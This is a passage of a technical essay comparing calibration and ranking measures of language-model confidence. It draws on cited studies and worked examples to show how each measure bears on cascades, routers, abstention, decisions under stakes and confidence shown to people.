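Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, makes the stronger claim that calibration is the part of a cascade most worth engineering. The test cascade used a 4-billion-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model to extract details such as the camera and lens from 75,000 search queries in a photo-management system. The raw score was the average gap between the probabilities of the small model's top two tokens. Isotonic regression converted this score into a probability of error and reduced ECE from 0.12 to 0.03. If a query costs 1 on the small model and 3.02 on the larger one, the cascade met its accuracy target at an average cost of 2.08, which Kotte reports as a saving of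 31 per cent.

This saving isn't evidence that calibration helped. Kotte chose the threshold by searching a validation set for the cheapest one that met the target. Isotonic regression preserves order except for ties, so the same search over the raw scores would have found a threshold at least as good on that set. A competing cascade that used entropy, a measure of how widely the token probabilities spread, cost 2.31. Kotte's advantage over that cascade more plausibly comes from better ranking of queries than from calibration.

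The saving is also smaller than it looks. Kotte's cost formula counts only the larger model's cost for an escalated query, although the small model has to answer first to produce a score. By that formula, an average cost of 2.08 means about 53 per cent of queries were escalated, and Kotte's costs for two other price ratios imply the same share. Counting both models' costs for those queries raises the average to about 2.61 and cuts the saving to about 13 per cent.

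A better test of the two senses comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues, who used their trained versions of Qwen3-8B in a cascade with a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Flash. They used half of 4,828 mathematics questions to set the cut. It had to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that for at most 1 per cent of questions, or 2 per cent in a second test, the cascade would keep a wrong answer when the stronger model had the right one. ReDoubt, CoCA and DCPO in the table are training methods that, like RLCR, reward accurate confidence.

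| Training | AUROC | ECE | Escalated, 1% limit | Escalated, 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT, then ReDoubt | 0.870 | 0.143 | 55.3% | 36.3% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 60.3% | 39.2% |
| CalibSFT, then CoCA | 0.856 | 0.185 | 71.7% | 51.2% |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.851 | 0.104 | 77.4% | 33.3% |
| DCPO only | 0.782 | 0.122 | 82.9% | 82.9% |

At the 1 per cent limit, models with a higher AUROC escalated fewer questions, while ECE was a poor predictor of how many a model escalated. For example, the model trained only with DCPO had a lower ECE than the one trained with CalibSFT and ReDoubt, but it escalated far more questions. At the 2 per cent limit, models with a higher AUROC no longer consistently escalated fewer questions. Of the four CalibSFT models, the one also trained with DCPO escalated the most at the 1 per cent limit but the fewest at 2 per cent.

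AUROC summarises the ranking over all possible cuts, but a cascade uses only one. The AUROCs here are averages over eight benchmarks, while the cascade applied a single cut to all the questions together, so its results also depended on how scores compared across benchmarks. The model trained only with DCPO escalated the same share of questions at both limits, probably because large groups of answers had the same score.

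The experiment also shows that escalating some questions takes more tokens than escalating others. At the 1 per cent limit, the RLCR model with CalibSFT kept about 40 per cent of the questions but saved only 17.9 per cent of the stronger model's tokens, presumably because the questions it kept needed short answers. A price rule with a constant *c* would overstate the savings from keeping such questions.

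### When the model decides for itself

When a model itself decides whether to hand over an item, no developer fits a threshold to its scores, so the model must both predict usefully which items it will get right and choose a sensible point at which to hand over. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, tested 11 models in a game that separates these two abilities. For each question, the model either answered or delegated to a teammate whose earlier results it had seen, with the aim of maximising the team's correct answers. The researchers had already tested each model on the same questions without the option to delegate.

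Delegating made eight of the models more accurate on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, but only two on SimpleQA. Some of the failures came from delegating too often (Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) or not often enough (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

The researchers also measured the correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had been right in the earlier test. Most models had a significant correlation on each of the four question sets, but no correlation exceeded 0.32. The threshold problem still partly affects this measure, because a model that delegates almost everything can't reach a high correlation even if it ranks the questions well. All these models are now old.

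### Why perfect confidence in the small model may not be enough

The calculations so far assumed that the larger model is equally likely to be right on every item. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, examined what happens without this assumption. In their notation, η₁(*x*) and η₂(*x*) are the chances that the first and second models are right on item *x*. Keeping the first model's answer has an expected loss of 1 − η₁(*x*), and escalating has an expected loss of 1 − η₂(*x*) + *c*. The best rule therefore escalates when

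η₂(*x*) − η₁(*x*) > *c*

The best rule depends on the difference between the two chances, η₁ − η₂. Escalating the items with the lowest η₁ is just as good if ranking by η₁ gives the same order as ranking by η₁ − η₂. This holds whenever η₂ is constant, as in the ten-question example.

To see where it fails, suppose the small model has a 0.5 chance of answering each of five medium questions correctly and a 0.1 chance on each of five very hard ones. The larger model has a 0.9 chance on each medium question and a 0.1 chance on each hard one. The small model reports its own chances exactly, so it has item match and the best in-advance ranking of its own outcomes. With a budget of five escalations, the cascade sends the five hard questions to the larger model, which gains nothing and loses 0.5 to the escalation penalty. Its average score is 2.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, less than the 3.0 from never escalating.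 Sending the medium questions instead would score 4.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations that cause this problem. The second model may be a specialist, good at only some items. Some labels may be wrong at random, so neither model can match them. Or the data may have changed since training in a way that affects the two models differently.

They demonstrated all three with image classifiers. In the specialist case, the first model learned all the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, while the second learned from all the dog pictures and only a fraction of the others. When the second model had all the training pictures, a rule that used only the first model's confidence worked about as well as one that used both models' confidence. When the second model had only 4 or 2 per cent of the non-dog pictures, the first rule worked clearly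 worse because it sent pictures of other things to a dog specialist.

Computing the second model's confidence on every item would use the computation that a cascade is meant to save. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict the difference between the two models' outcomes from the first model's probabilities alone. This improved the cascades in all three situations. The benefit was small when the second model was good at everything, and with 8 per cent of the non-dog pictures the network fitted its training data too closely and failed on new pictures.

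Burleigh's results suggest that language-model cascades can have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.819 over all the decisions but only 0.471 on the 139 that Claude Haiku escalated. It still did better on these than Haiku, whose kappa was 0.211. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong student answers, so comparing the escalated decisions with the full set is rough, but the escalated decisions were clearly harder for Opus too.

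Kotte checked for this effect and found almost none. The larger model's accuracy score was 0.928 on escalated queries and 0.932 overall. But this check compares averages over large groups, and the larger model's accuracy varied with what it had to extract. It scored 0.98 on focal lengths and only 0.86 on lenses.

A cascade can be more accurate than its larger model, but only because of answers it keeps:

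accuracy of cascade − accuracy of larger model = *a* − *b*

Here *a* is the share of all items that the cascade keeps and that only the small model gets right, and *b* is the share that it keeps and that only the larger model gets right. Kept items that both models get right or both get wrong make no difference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used Jev, the decision model that Brom audited, as the cheap judge and found very few kept items that only Jev got right, at most 14 in the best cascade for each set of graded judgements.

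Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 on six of the seven sets of graded judgements and 0.49 on the other. It did much better on yes/no judgements, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86 and an ECE of 0.056 to 0.096. On the graded sets, the errors Jev shared with other judges were most common among its most confident verdicts, where they made up 80.5 to 92.8 per cent of its errors. Escalating those errors would mostly have replaced one wrong verdict with another. The small model's AUROC and ECE can't show this, because both are calculated only from its own outcomes.

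### Scores from several models

A router that chooses among several models should pick the one with the largest *p* − *c*, where *p* is the model's chance of being right and *c* is its cost. If the costs are equal, the scores don't have to be probabilities as long as they are on the same scale, so the router would still make the right choices if training had cubed every model's odds. If the costs differ, the router needs actual probabilities because the size of the difference between two models' chances matters.

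*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) used a related rule, which gives an item to the small model when that model's confidence is high relative to the large model's. Temperature scaling improved the trade-off between accuracy and the share of items handled by the small model on all the language datasets tested. Such scaling often changes little in a cascade that uses a single model's confidence, because it mostly preserves the order of the items. This rule compares two models, so rescaling their scores by different amounts can change which items have the largest difference between the two scores.

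Level match for each model separately still isn't enough for a good choice. Take the benchmark with 100 history and 100 chemistry questions, and suppose a router can choose between two models:

| Model | Reports, history | Accuracy, history | Reports, chemistry | Accuracy, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both models have an ECE of 0 on the whole benchmark, and both get 60 per cent of the questions right. A router that picks the model with the higher score sends history to B and chemistry to A. It gets 70 + 30 = 100 of the 200 questions right, or 50 per cent, which is worse than using either model alone. Sending history to A and chemistry to B would get 70 per cent right.

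The router fails because B's scores depend on the subject and A's scores are wrong within each subject. To choose correctly, the router needs A's scores to match A's accuracy among items that share a given score from B. Multicalibration by subject would be enough here because it would change A's scores to 0.9 and 0.3.

### Confidence before and after solving

A router in the strict sense has to use confidence reports from before the attempt, which are often worse. Kale compared reports before and after solving for two models, in trivia, mathematics and logic puzzles:

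| Model and domain | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

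The value of waiting for an answer depends on the decision rule. Kale compares the cost of waiting with the improvement in ECE. That improvement was largest for GPT-5.4 on logic puzzles, where ECE fell by about 0.2. This could help a price rule a great deal, but AUROC rose by only 0.011, so a budget rule would gain almost nothing. For Claude on mathematics, both rules would benefit. For Claude on logic puzzles, waiting made the stated rates clearly worse and may have harmed the ranking, although the 95 per cent intervals for the two AUROCs overlap.

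The ten-question example gives an idea of what Claude's improvement in mathematics is worth. Suppose each answer from the small model now costs *d*. A router with no ranking, like one that uses F's scores, sends everything to the larger model, never pays *d* and earns 8.0. A cascade pays *d* ten times. Suppose its confidence report is high for 79 per cent of right answers and 21 per cent of wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. On average it keeps 4.74 right answers and 0.84 wrong ones and escalates the other 4.42, so it earns

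4.74 + 4.42 × 0.8 − 10*d* = 8.28 − 10*d*

The cascade beats the router only if *d* is below about 0.028, which is roughly a quarter of the cost of escalating. Waiting is worth much more when there is a limit of four escalations. A router that chooses at random then earns 6.8 − 6*d*, and the cascade earns about 8.1 − 10*d*, so the cascade is better unless *d* exceeds about 0.3.

Kale didn't run a router, and the token limit may have exaggerated the benefit of waiting. The models could write at most 450 tokens, which is short for step-by-step mathematics. If some answers stopped before reaching a result, a model could detect this from the answer but could hardly have predicted it from the question.

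In-advance reports were weakest on questions about local events, where a router might need them most. Kale also asked 201 Marathi questions about local events in the Marathi-speaking part of India. On these, in-advance reports had an AUROC of 0.521 for GPT-5.4 and 0.558 for Claude, with ECEs of 0.421 and 0.378. Translating the ordinary trivia questions into Marathi had raised ECE by at most about 0.05, so language alone doesn't explain the difference. These reports would give a router little basis for choosing which local questions to send to a search tool or another model.

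### The chance for one response and the chance for the item

Even a perfect in-advance report can't do everything a report on a finished answer can. Before the attempt, the best possible score for an item is μ(*x*), the model's chance of getting it right, which Yang and colleagues call query-level confidence. For any score *s* that depends only on the item, the expected squared error on a single attempt is

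E[(*s* − outcome)²] = (*s* − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The second term comes from the randomness of the attempt. No choice of *s* can remove it, but a score that depends on the answer can.

Suppose the small model has a 0.6 chance of answering each of the ten questions correctly. F's reports then have item match, so a router can't get better information about the small model, and it can earn at most 8.0 under the price rule. A cascade that recognises wrong answers perfectly earns 9.2 − 10*d* on average. A router should therefore estimate μ(*x*) for each available model, and a cascade should estimate the chance that the answer it already has is right.

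After a failed attempt, the chance for the item becomes useful again because the cascade can use it to decide whether to try the small model once more. Suppose a cascade knows that an answer is wrong, the small model's chance μ of answering that item correctly is 0.7, escalating is worth 0.8, and another small-model answer costs 0.02. Trying once more and escalating only after a second failure is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.92, assuming that the cascade can also recognise the second failure and that the two attempts are independent given the item. If μ were 0.05, the same plan would be worth 0.79, and the cascade should escalate at once. The failed answer's score could be near 0 in both cases, so the cascade can't use it to tell them apart.

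Yang and colleagues name routing as a use for query-level scores, but they tested the scores on a related task, deciding how many attempts to make at each question. The open model gpt-oss-20b solved more problems from a set of 500 mathematics problems when either a probe or stated percentages guided that decision than when every question got the same number of attempts.

Their results also suggest caution about using one estimator for mixed traffic. They measured error as the mean squared difference between each score and the share of right answers in 100 attempts. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on trivia questions had an error of 0.108 on questions of the same kind. On a checked version of SimpleQA, a probe trained on mathematics had an error of 0.830 and the model's stated percentages had an error of 0.474, while random scores would have had 0.311. A router that used either score would send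 obscure factual questions to Qwen3-8B with high confidence and get most of them wrong.

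## Which sense abstention, action and reports to people need

Many systems have no stronger model to handle doubtful items. People can still use confidence reports to predict how many answers are wrong, withhold enough answers that few of the rest are wrong, decide whether acting on an answer is worth the risk, or judge an answer they are reading. Each use needs a different combination of ranking and accurate rates.

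### Predicting the number of errors

Adding up a model's scores gives the number of right answers they predict, so this use needs only average match. In the ten-question example, F's and Y's scores both correctly imply four errors, while O's add up to 9.62 and imply fewer than one.

If new questions resemble old ones, past accuracy alone forecasts the number of right answers as well as confidence reports would. The reports become useful when the mix of questions changes. In the two-subject benchmark, a constant report of 0.6 and separate reports of 0.9 for history and 0.3 for chemistry both predict 120 right answers out of 200. Suppose the next batch has 150 history and 50 chemistry questions. The model should get 135 + 15 = 150 right, as the separate reports predict, but the constant report still predicts 120. Forecasts for a changing mix therefore need reports that match the model's accuracy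 within each group.

Scores that distinguish easy items from hard ones also narrow the range of likely totals. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 0.15 chance on each of 40 others, and its errors are independent. Its expected total is 60 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.09 + 40 × 0.1275), or 3.2. Someone who knows only the average chance of 0.6 would calculate a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.24), or 4.9, and plan for a wider range than necessary.

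### Abstaining to reach a target error rate

To reach a target error rate, a system has to choose which answers to withhold first and when to stop withholding. Ranking is enough to set the order, but choosing when to stop requires either labelled items or scores that match frequencies.

Suppose a user wants at most 5 per cent of the answers given to be wrong. If the scores have level match, the expected error rate among those answers is one minus their mean score, so the user can lower the cut until the mean falls to 0.95. This cut can be below 0.95. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a cut at *t* gives a mean of (1 + *t*)/2, so a cut at 0.9 meets the target and keeps 10 per cent of the answers, while a cut at 0.95 would keep only 5 per cent.

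O's ten scores average 0.962, so this method would keep all ten answers, and 40 per cent of them would be wrong. With labelled items, the user would put the cut between 0.92 and 0.99 and keep the six right answers. From F's scores, the user would correctly conclude that no cut meets the target, so the only safe choice is to withhold every answer.

Checking a strict target takes many labelled items. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of kept answers are wrong, a developer must check at least 59 kept answers and find no errors, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

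In the simulation by Yona and colleagues described earlier, a weak ranking made the system withhold many correct answers even though the rates were accurate. They drew scores for 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, from two overlapping distributions chosen to resemble the results of Nakkiran and colleagues. Isotonic regression then reduced the smoothed calibration error to about 0.014. With an AUROC of 0.71 and a target error rate of 5 per cent, the system answered 36 of every 100 questions correctly and 5 wrongly. It withheld the other 59 answers, including 52 per cent of all the correct ones.

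The 5 per cent here is a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. About 12 per cent of the 41 answers it gives are wrong. With the two distributions in the paper, a user who wanted only 5 per cent of the given answers to be wrong would need a cut so high that only about 2 of the 75 right answers remained.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) measures abstention by the share of kept answers that are right and the share of all questions answered wrongly. Both measures are averaged over possible cutoffs and depend only on the order of the scores. In its tests, all three models were worse at abstention after training with RLCR, which rewards accurate confidence, and this is consistent with their lower AUROC.

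However, AUROC doesn't determine how many right answers a user must give up to avoid errors. Another score for the same 100 answers could assign 42 per cent of the right answers a value of 1 and everything else 0.5. Its AUROC would be 0.42 + 0.58/2, again 0.71, but a user could keep about 31 right answers with no errors. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers against errors instead of reporting AUROC alone.

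Their review of published AUROCs supports the choice of 0.71 as realistic for factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. They conjecture that models may lack the information to separate all their right answers from the wrong ones. Published AUROCs are only indirect evidence for this, because they measure existing scores and a better method might extract more information from the same model.

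Results for medical questions vary just as widely. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) ranked answers by the gap between the probabilities of the top two options. The table gives a model's error rate when it answers all questions and when it answers only the 60 or 20 per cent it is most confident about.

| Model and language | All | Top 60% | Top 20% |
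|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.439 | 0.308 | 0.098 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.570 | 0.493 | 0.354 |
| Jais, English | 0.631 | 0.590 | 0.448 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.692 | 0.658 | 0.543 |

The four rows rank in the same order by average error over all cuts as they do by AUROC. Even in the best case, a model that answers only the top fifth of questions gives 18 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 56 if it answered all of them.

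Comparing models by ECE can lead to the wrong choice of model for abstention. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes three models that assign probabilities to possible decisions in a single pass. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, had a higher ECE but was the best of the three at abstention. Withholding the least confident fifth of decisions brought its accuracy to 94.7 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for the smallest. Its advantage remained after a correction for its higher overall accuracy. The paper still advises developers to set the confidence threshold using labelled data from their own application.

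A confidence threshold that works on average may fail for some of the people it affects. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion to 2,364 medical exam questions that didn't depend on either. When the sentence described the patient as homosexual, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell by 3.05 percentage points, but its mean confidence fell by only 0.13. A fixed threshold would therefore probably let more wrong answers through for these patients.

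The evidence for worse calibration in other models is less clear. OpenBioLLM-70B's Brier score rose by 32 per cent, from about 0.10 to 0.13, which Testoni and Calixto interpret as worse calibration. But its accuracy also fell from 77.4 to 70.2 per cent, which alone raises the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition by 0.034, enough to explain the whole increase in the Brier score.

### Acting under stakes

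Suppose acting on a right answer gains *g*, acting on a wrong one loses *l*, and declining to act earns 0. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, acting has an expected value of

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

This is positive when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

The number on the right is the break-even chance. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, it is 3/4. The four sets of scores then lead to these results:

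| Scores | Answers acted on | Right | Wrong | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (always 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O (0.99 or 0.92) | 10 | 6 | 4 | −6 |
| O, recalibrated to 1 and 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Y (yes = 1, no = 0) | 6 | 2 | 4 | −10 |

F's accurate rate prevents a loss but earns nothing. O's ranking is worth 6, but only after recalibration.

As with the price rule for escalation, a misstated rate changes the decision only if it and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the break-even chance, so scores need to be most accurate near that point. For example, if the break-even chance is 0.75, overstating 0.6 as 0.8 leads the user to act when they should decline. The expected loss from a wrong decision is (*g* + *l*) times the distance between the true chance and the break-even chance, which in this example is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6.

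High stakes make the required accuracy hard to check. If a mistake does 100 times as much harm as a right answer does good, answering breaks even when the chance of being right is about 0.99. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that answers at a given score are at least 99 per cent accurate takes 299 such answers without an error. A model that writes percentages only in steps of five can't express the difference between 98 and 99.5 per cent.

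Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested ranking and recalibration separately. Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions. A right answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ, and a withheld one earned 0, so showing an answer broke even on average when its chance of being right was τ. The system showed an answer only if the answer's score exceeded τ. They compared the model's raw P(True) scores, the same scores after Platt scaling, and the scores of a selector, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 examples to recognise right answers. The results below are averages over τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85.

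| Scores | AUROC | Answered | Wrong among answered | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw P(True) | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −7.5 |
| Recalibrated P(True) | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 |
| Selector, recalibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 |

The first two rows have the same ranking, so recalibration alone turned the loss into a gain. The selector's better ranking let the system give more answers with fewer errors. The difference was clearest at a break-even chance of 0.85, where recalibrated P(True) released two of the 2,000 answers and the selector released about a fifth.

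Neither set of recalibrated scores produced a gain on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, where the developers kept the map fitted on TriviaQA. The selector lost 1.2 points per 100 questions, although its AUROC there was 0.787, slightly higher than that of P(True) on TriviaQA. At a break-even chance of 0.65, the selector loses points if more than 35 per cent of the answers it releases are wrong, and 45.7 per cent were. This was partly due to strict grading. A person using ChatGPT for help reviewed 150 responses from the two datasets and judged 40 to be right that the automatic grader had marked wrong. These corrections reduced the selector's loss on NQ-Open to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

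### Models that choose whether to act

In the examples so far, a program applies the cut. Barkan and colleagues let models make the choice themselves. In each trial, a model received nine offers of paid programming work, one after another. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, so the break-even chance was 0.5. With each new offer, the model could see its earlier decisions and results.

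The tasks came from two pools, one of 271 tasks that every model had solved and one of 193 that every model had failed. The researchers adjusted the pools slightly for two models released later. They built a trial for each of the 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so half the tasks at each position were solvable across the trials. Accepting every offer or declining every offer earns nothing on average, while perfect choices earn 50 cents per offer.

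The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth offer than on the first. Their AUROC rose only slightly, so most of the improvement came from accepting fewer offers. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions, and its profit stayed near zero.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. If a model accepts a share *H* of the solvable tasks and a share *A* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer is

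½*H* − ½*A*

Suppose it first accepts 95 per cent of the solvable tasks and 85 per cent of the unsolvable ones, for a profit of 5 cents. With a stricter cut on the same scores, it accepts 65 and 35 per cent and earns 15 cents. The ranking of the tasks hasn't changed, and an ROC curve through these two points has an area of 0.66. The stricter cut raises the profit only because the scores already ranked the tasks better than chance. With F's constant scores, *H* and *A* would be equal on average for any acceptance rate, so the profit would stay at zero.

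The two pools make the test of ranking easier, because a model doesn't need to know anything specific about itself to tell tasks that every model solves from tasks that no model solves. Ordinary work would include more borderline tasks.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the chances they stated. At each level of accumulated profit, the confidence threshold that best separated accepted offers from declined ones predicted nearly all decisions. The models were also risk-averse, accepting only when their stated chance of success was better than even. The fit is less impressive for models that accept almost everything, because a very low threshold predicts almost all their decisions whether or not they use their confidence.

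Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100, and abstaining scored 0. The models almost never abstained, even when they needed more than a 90% chance of being right to break even. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

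The two studies are compatible. Barkan and colleagues used a single pair of stakes, repeatedly warned the models to decline doubtful work and showed them their losses. Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the stakes, and the models failed to adjust the confidence threshold below which they abstained. At penalties up to 5, their decisions still mostly agreed with their stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise found that models' confidence predicted when they would abstain. Models may therefore rank items correctly when deciding which to abstain on, but still set the wrong threshold for the stakes.

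Wang, Zhou and colleagues then applied the break-even rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this reduced the losses of all ten models. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 nano's result rose from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. The researchers take this as evidence that the confidence reports were useful. But all ten results were still below 0, the score a model would get by always abstaining. With ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85, the reports were too inflated to determine when a model should answer.

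### What people need from a percentage

When a system shows a percentage to a person, its developer usually doesn't know the stakes. One reader may want an answer for a quiz and another for a decision about medicine. Their break-even points differ, so the percentages have to match frequencies over the whole scale. The percentages also have to vary between answers to help a reader choose which answers to check.

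Most chatbots show no percentage, so readers have to infer confidence from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well they do it. Across two experiments with 301 participants, each person read answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They couldn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers computed from token probabilities. With the models' ordinary explanations, the AUROCs were:

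| Model and question type | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates had a much higher ECE than the models' confidence. On multiple-choice questions, people mainly overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence about equally, which may have made the models' ranking look better than it would on ordinary questions.

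The second experiment varied the length of the explanations and whether the models said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People gave higher estimates that an answer was right when the model expressed more confidence. Longer explanations also raised these estimates, but did not improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of confidence.

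The researchers then simulated a system that says "not sure" when the model's confidence is low and "sure" when it is high, by keeping only the estimates where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed, but the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, whereas the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. A warning helps most when the reader can look up the answer or ask someone who knows.

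People may not need accurate percentages if they can learn what the numbers mean. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with an AI whose confidence was too high, too low or reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. They learned from experience to correct for all three. This weakens the case for frequency calibration when someone uses the same system often and soon finds out whether it was right. A person who asks one medical question and never finds out the correct answer can't learn to make this correction. And even with experience, people couldn't extract a ranking from F's reports.

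The form of the report matters too. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier findings that showing percentages can improve people's performance and make their trust more accurate, and that reactions to verbal hedges depend heavily on the phrasing. Readers may therefore form different estimates from two hedges that a developer considers equivalent.

Yona and colleagues propose a different goal for communication with people, which they call faithful uncertainty. A model's wording should match its own uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty matches the facts. They measure a model's confidence in a claim by the share of repeated answers that don't contradict it. They measure the decisiveness of the wording by the chance a reader would give the claim from the language alone, as estimated by another language model. Then

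faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

An adjusted version gives equal weight to each level of confidence. A model scores 0.5 if its hedges are unrelated to its confidence, and current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7.

Hedging keeps answers that abstention would discard. In the simulation, about two thirds of the 59 withheld answers were right. A reader who saw them marked as uncertain could still use them as leads.

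But faithful wording can be no more reliable than the agreement among answers it is based on. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, repeated its most common answers to SimpleQA questions far more often than those answers were right, so perfectly faithful wording would have made it sound much too sure. Yona and colleagues accept such confident errors as "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix, but these errors do the most harm to a reader deciding whether to act.

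### Which measure should come first

Yona and colleagues want research on factual errors to prioritize measures of ranking over measures of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result reported with a calibration score, and they call AUROC "less interpretable and less useful for deployment". Each position is right about some uses.

The argument for ranking is that accurate rates don't guarantee a useful ranking, as Reporter F shows, and that removing errors without losing right answers requires a good one. This holds for abstention, but not for predicting the number of errors, where ranking can be useless. A good ranking is also not enough for action, since Reporter O ranks perfectly and loses 6 where F loses nothing.

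Its remaining premise is that current models rank answers too weakly to make errors rare without withholding too many correct ones. How far this is true depends on how many correct answers a user will give up and on the shape of the whole curve, as the two scores with an AUROC of 0.71 show. The curve that Yona and colleagues recommend shows that shape, but it stays the same if every score is inflated, so it can't show whether a cut at 0.9 will meet a target or whether a reader should believe "90 per cent".

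Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticise AUROC for the same insensitivity to inflated scores. This defect is serious when a reader, or an agent with a fixed cutoff and no labelled data, takes the scores at face value. It matters much less when a developer uses labelled items to set the cutoff.

Their case for calibration also relies partly on ranking. They compare two models that are both right 90 per cent of the time and prefer the one whose confidence tracks correctness, because it flags its errors. Flagging errors is discriminatory calibration, which their definition doesn't require. They acknowledge that a constant report can be perfectly calibrated, but later call hedging on every response a calibration failure. This inconsistency affects their proposal, because a benchmark that added only an ECE column would give the best possible ECE to a constant report equal to the model's accuracy.

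The choice between the two measures depends largely on whether labelled data from the intended use exist. A developer can use such data to correct the rates but not the ranking, so it makes sense to choose the model that ranks best and then fit the map or the cutoff. Without such data, a good ranking can still lead to losses. On NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues' selector ranked answers better than the original model did, but under the original grading a user would have scored higher by withholding every answer.
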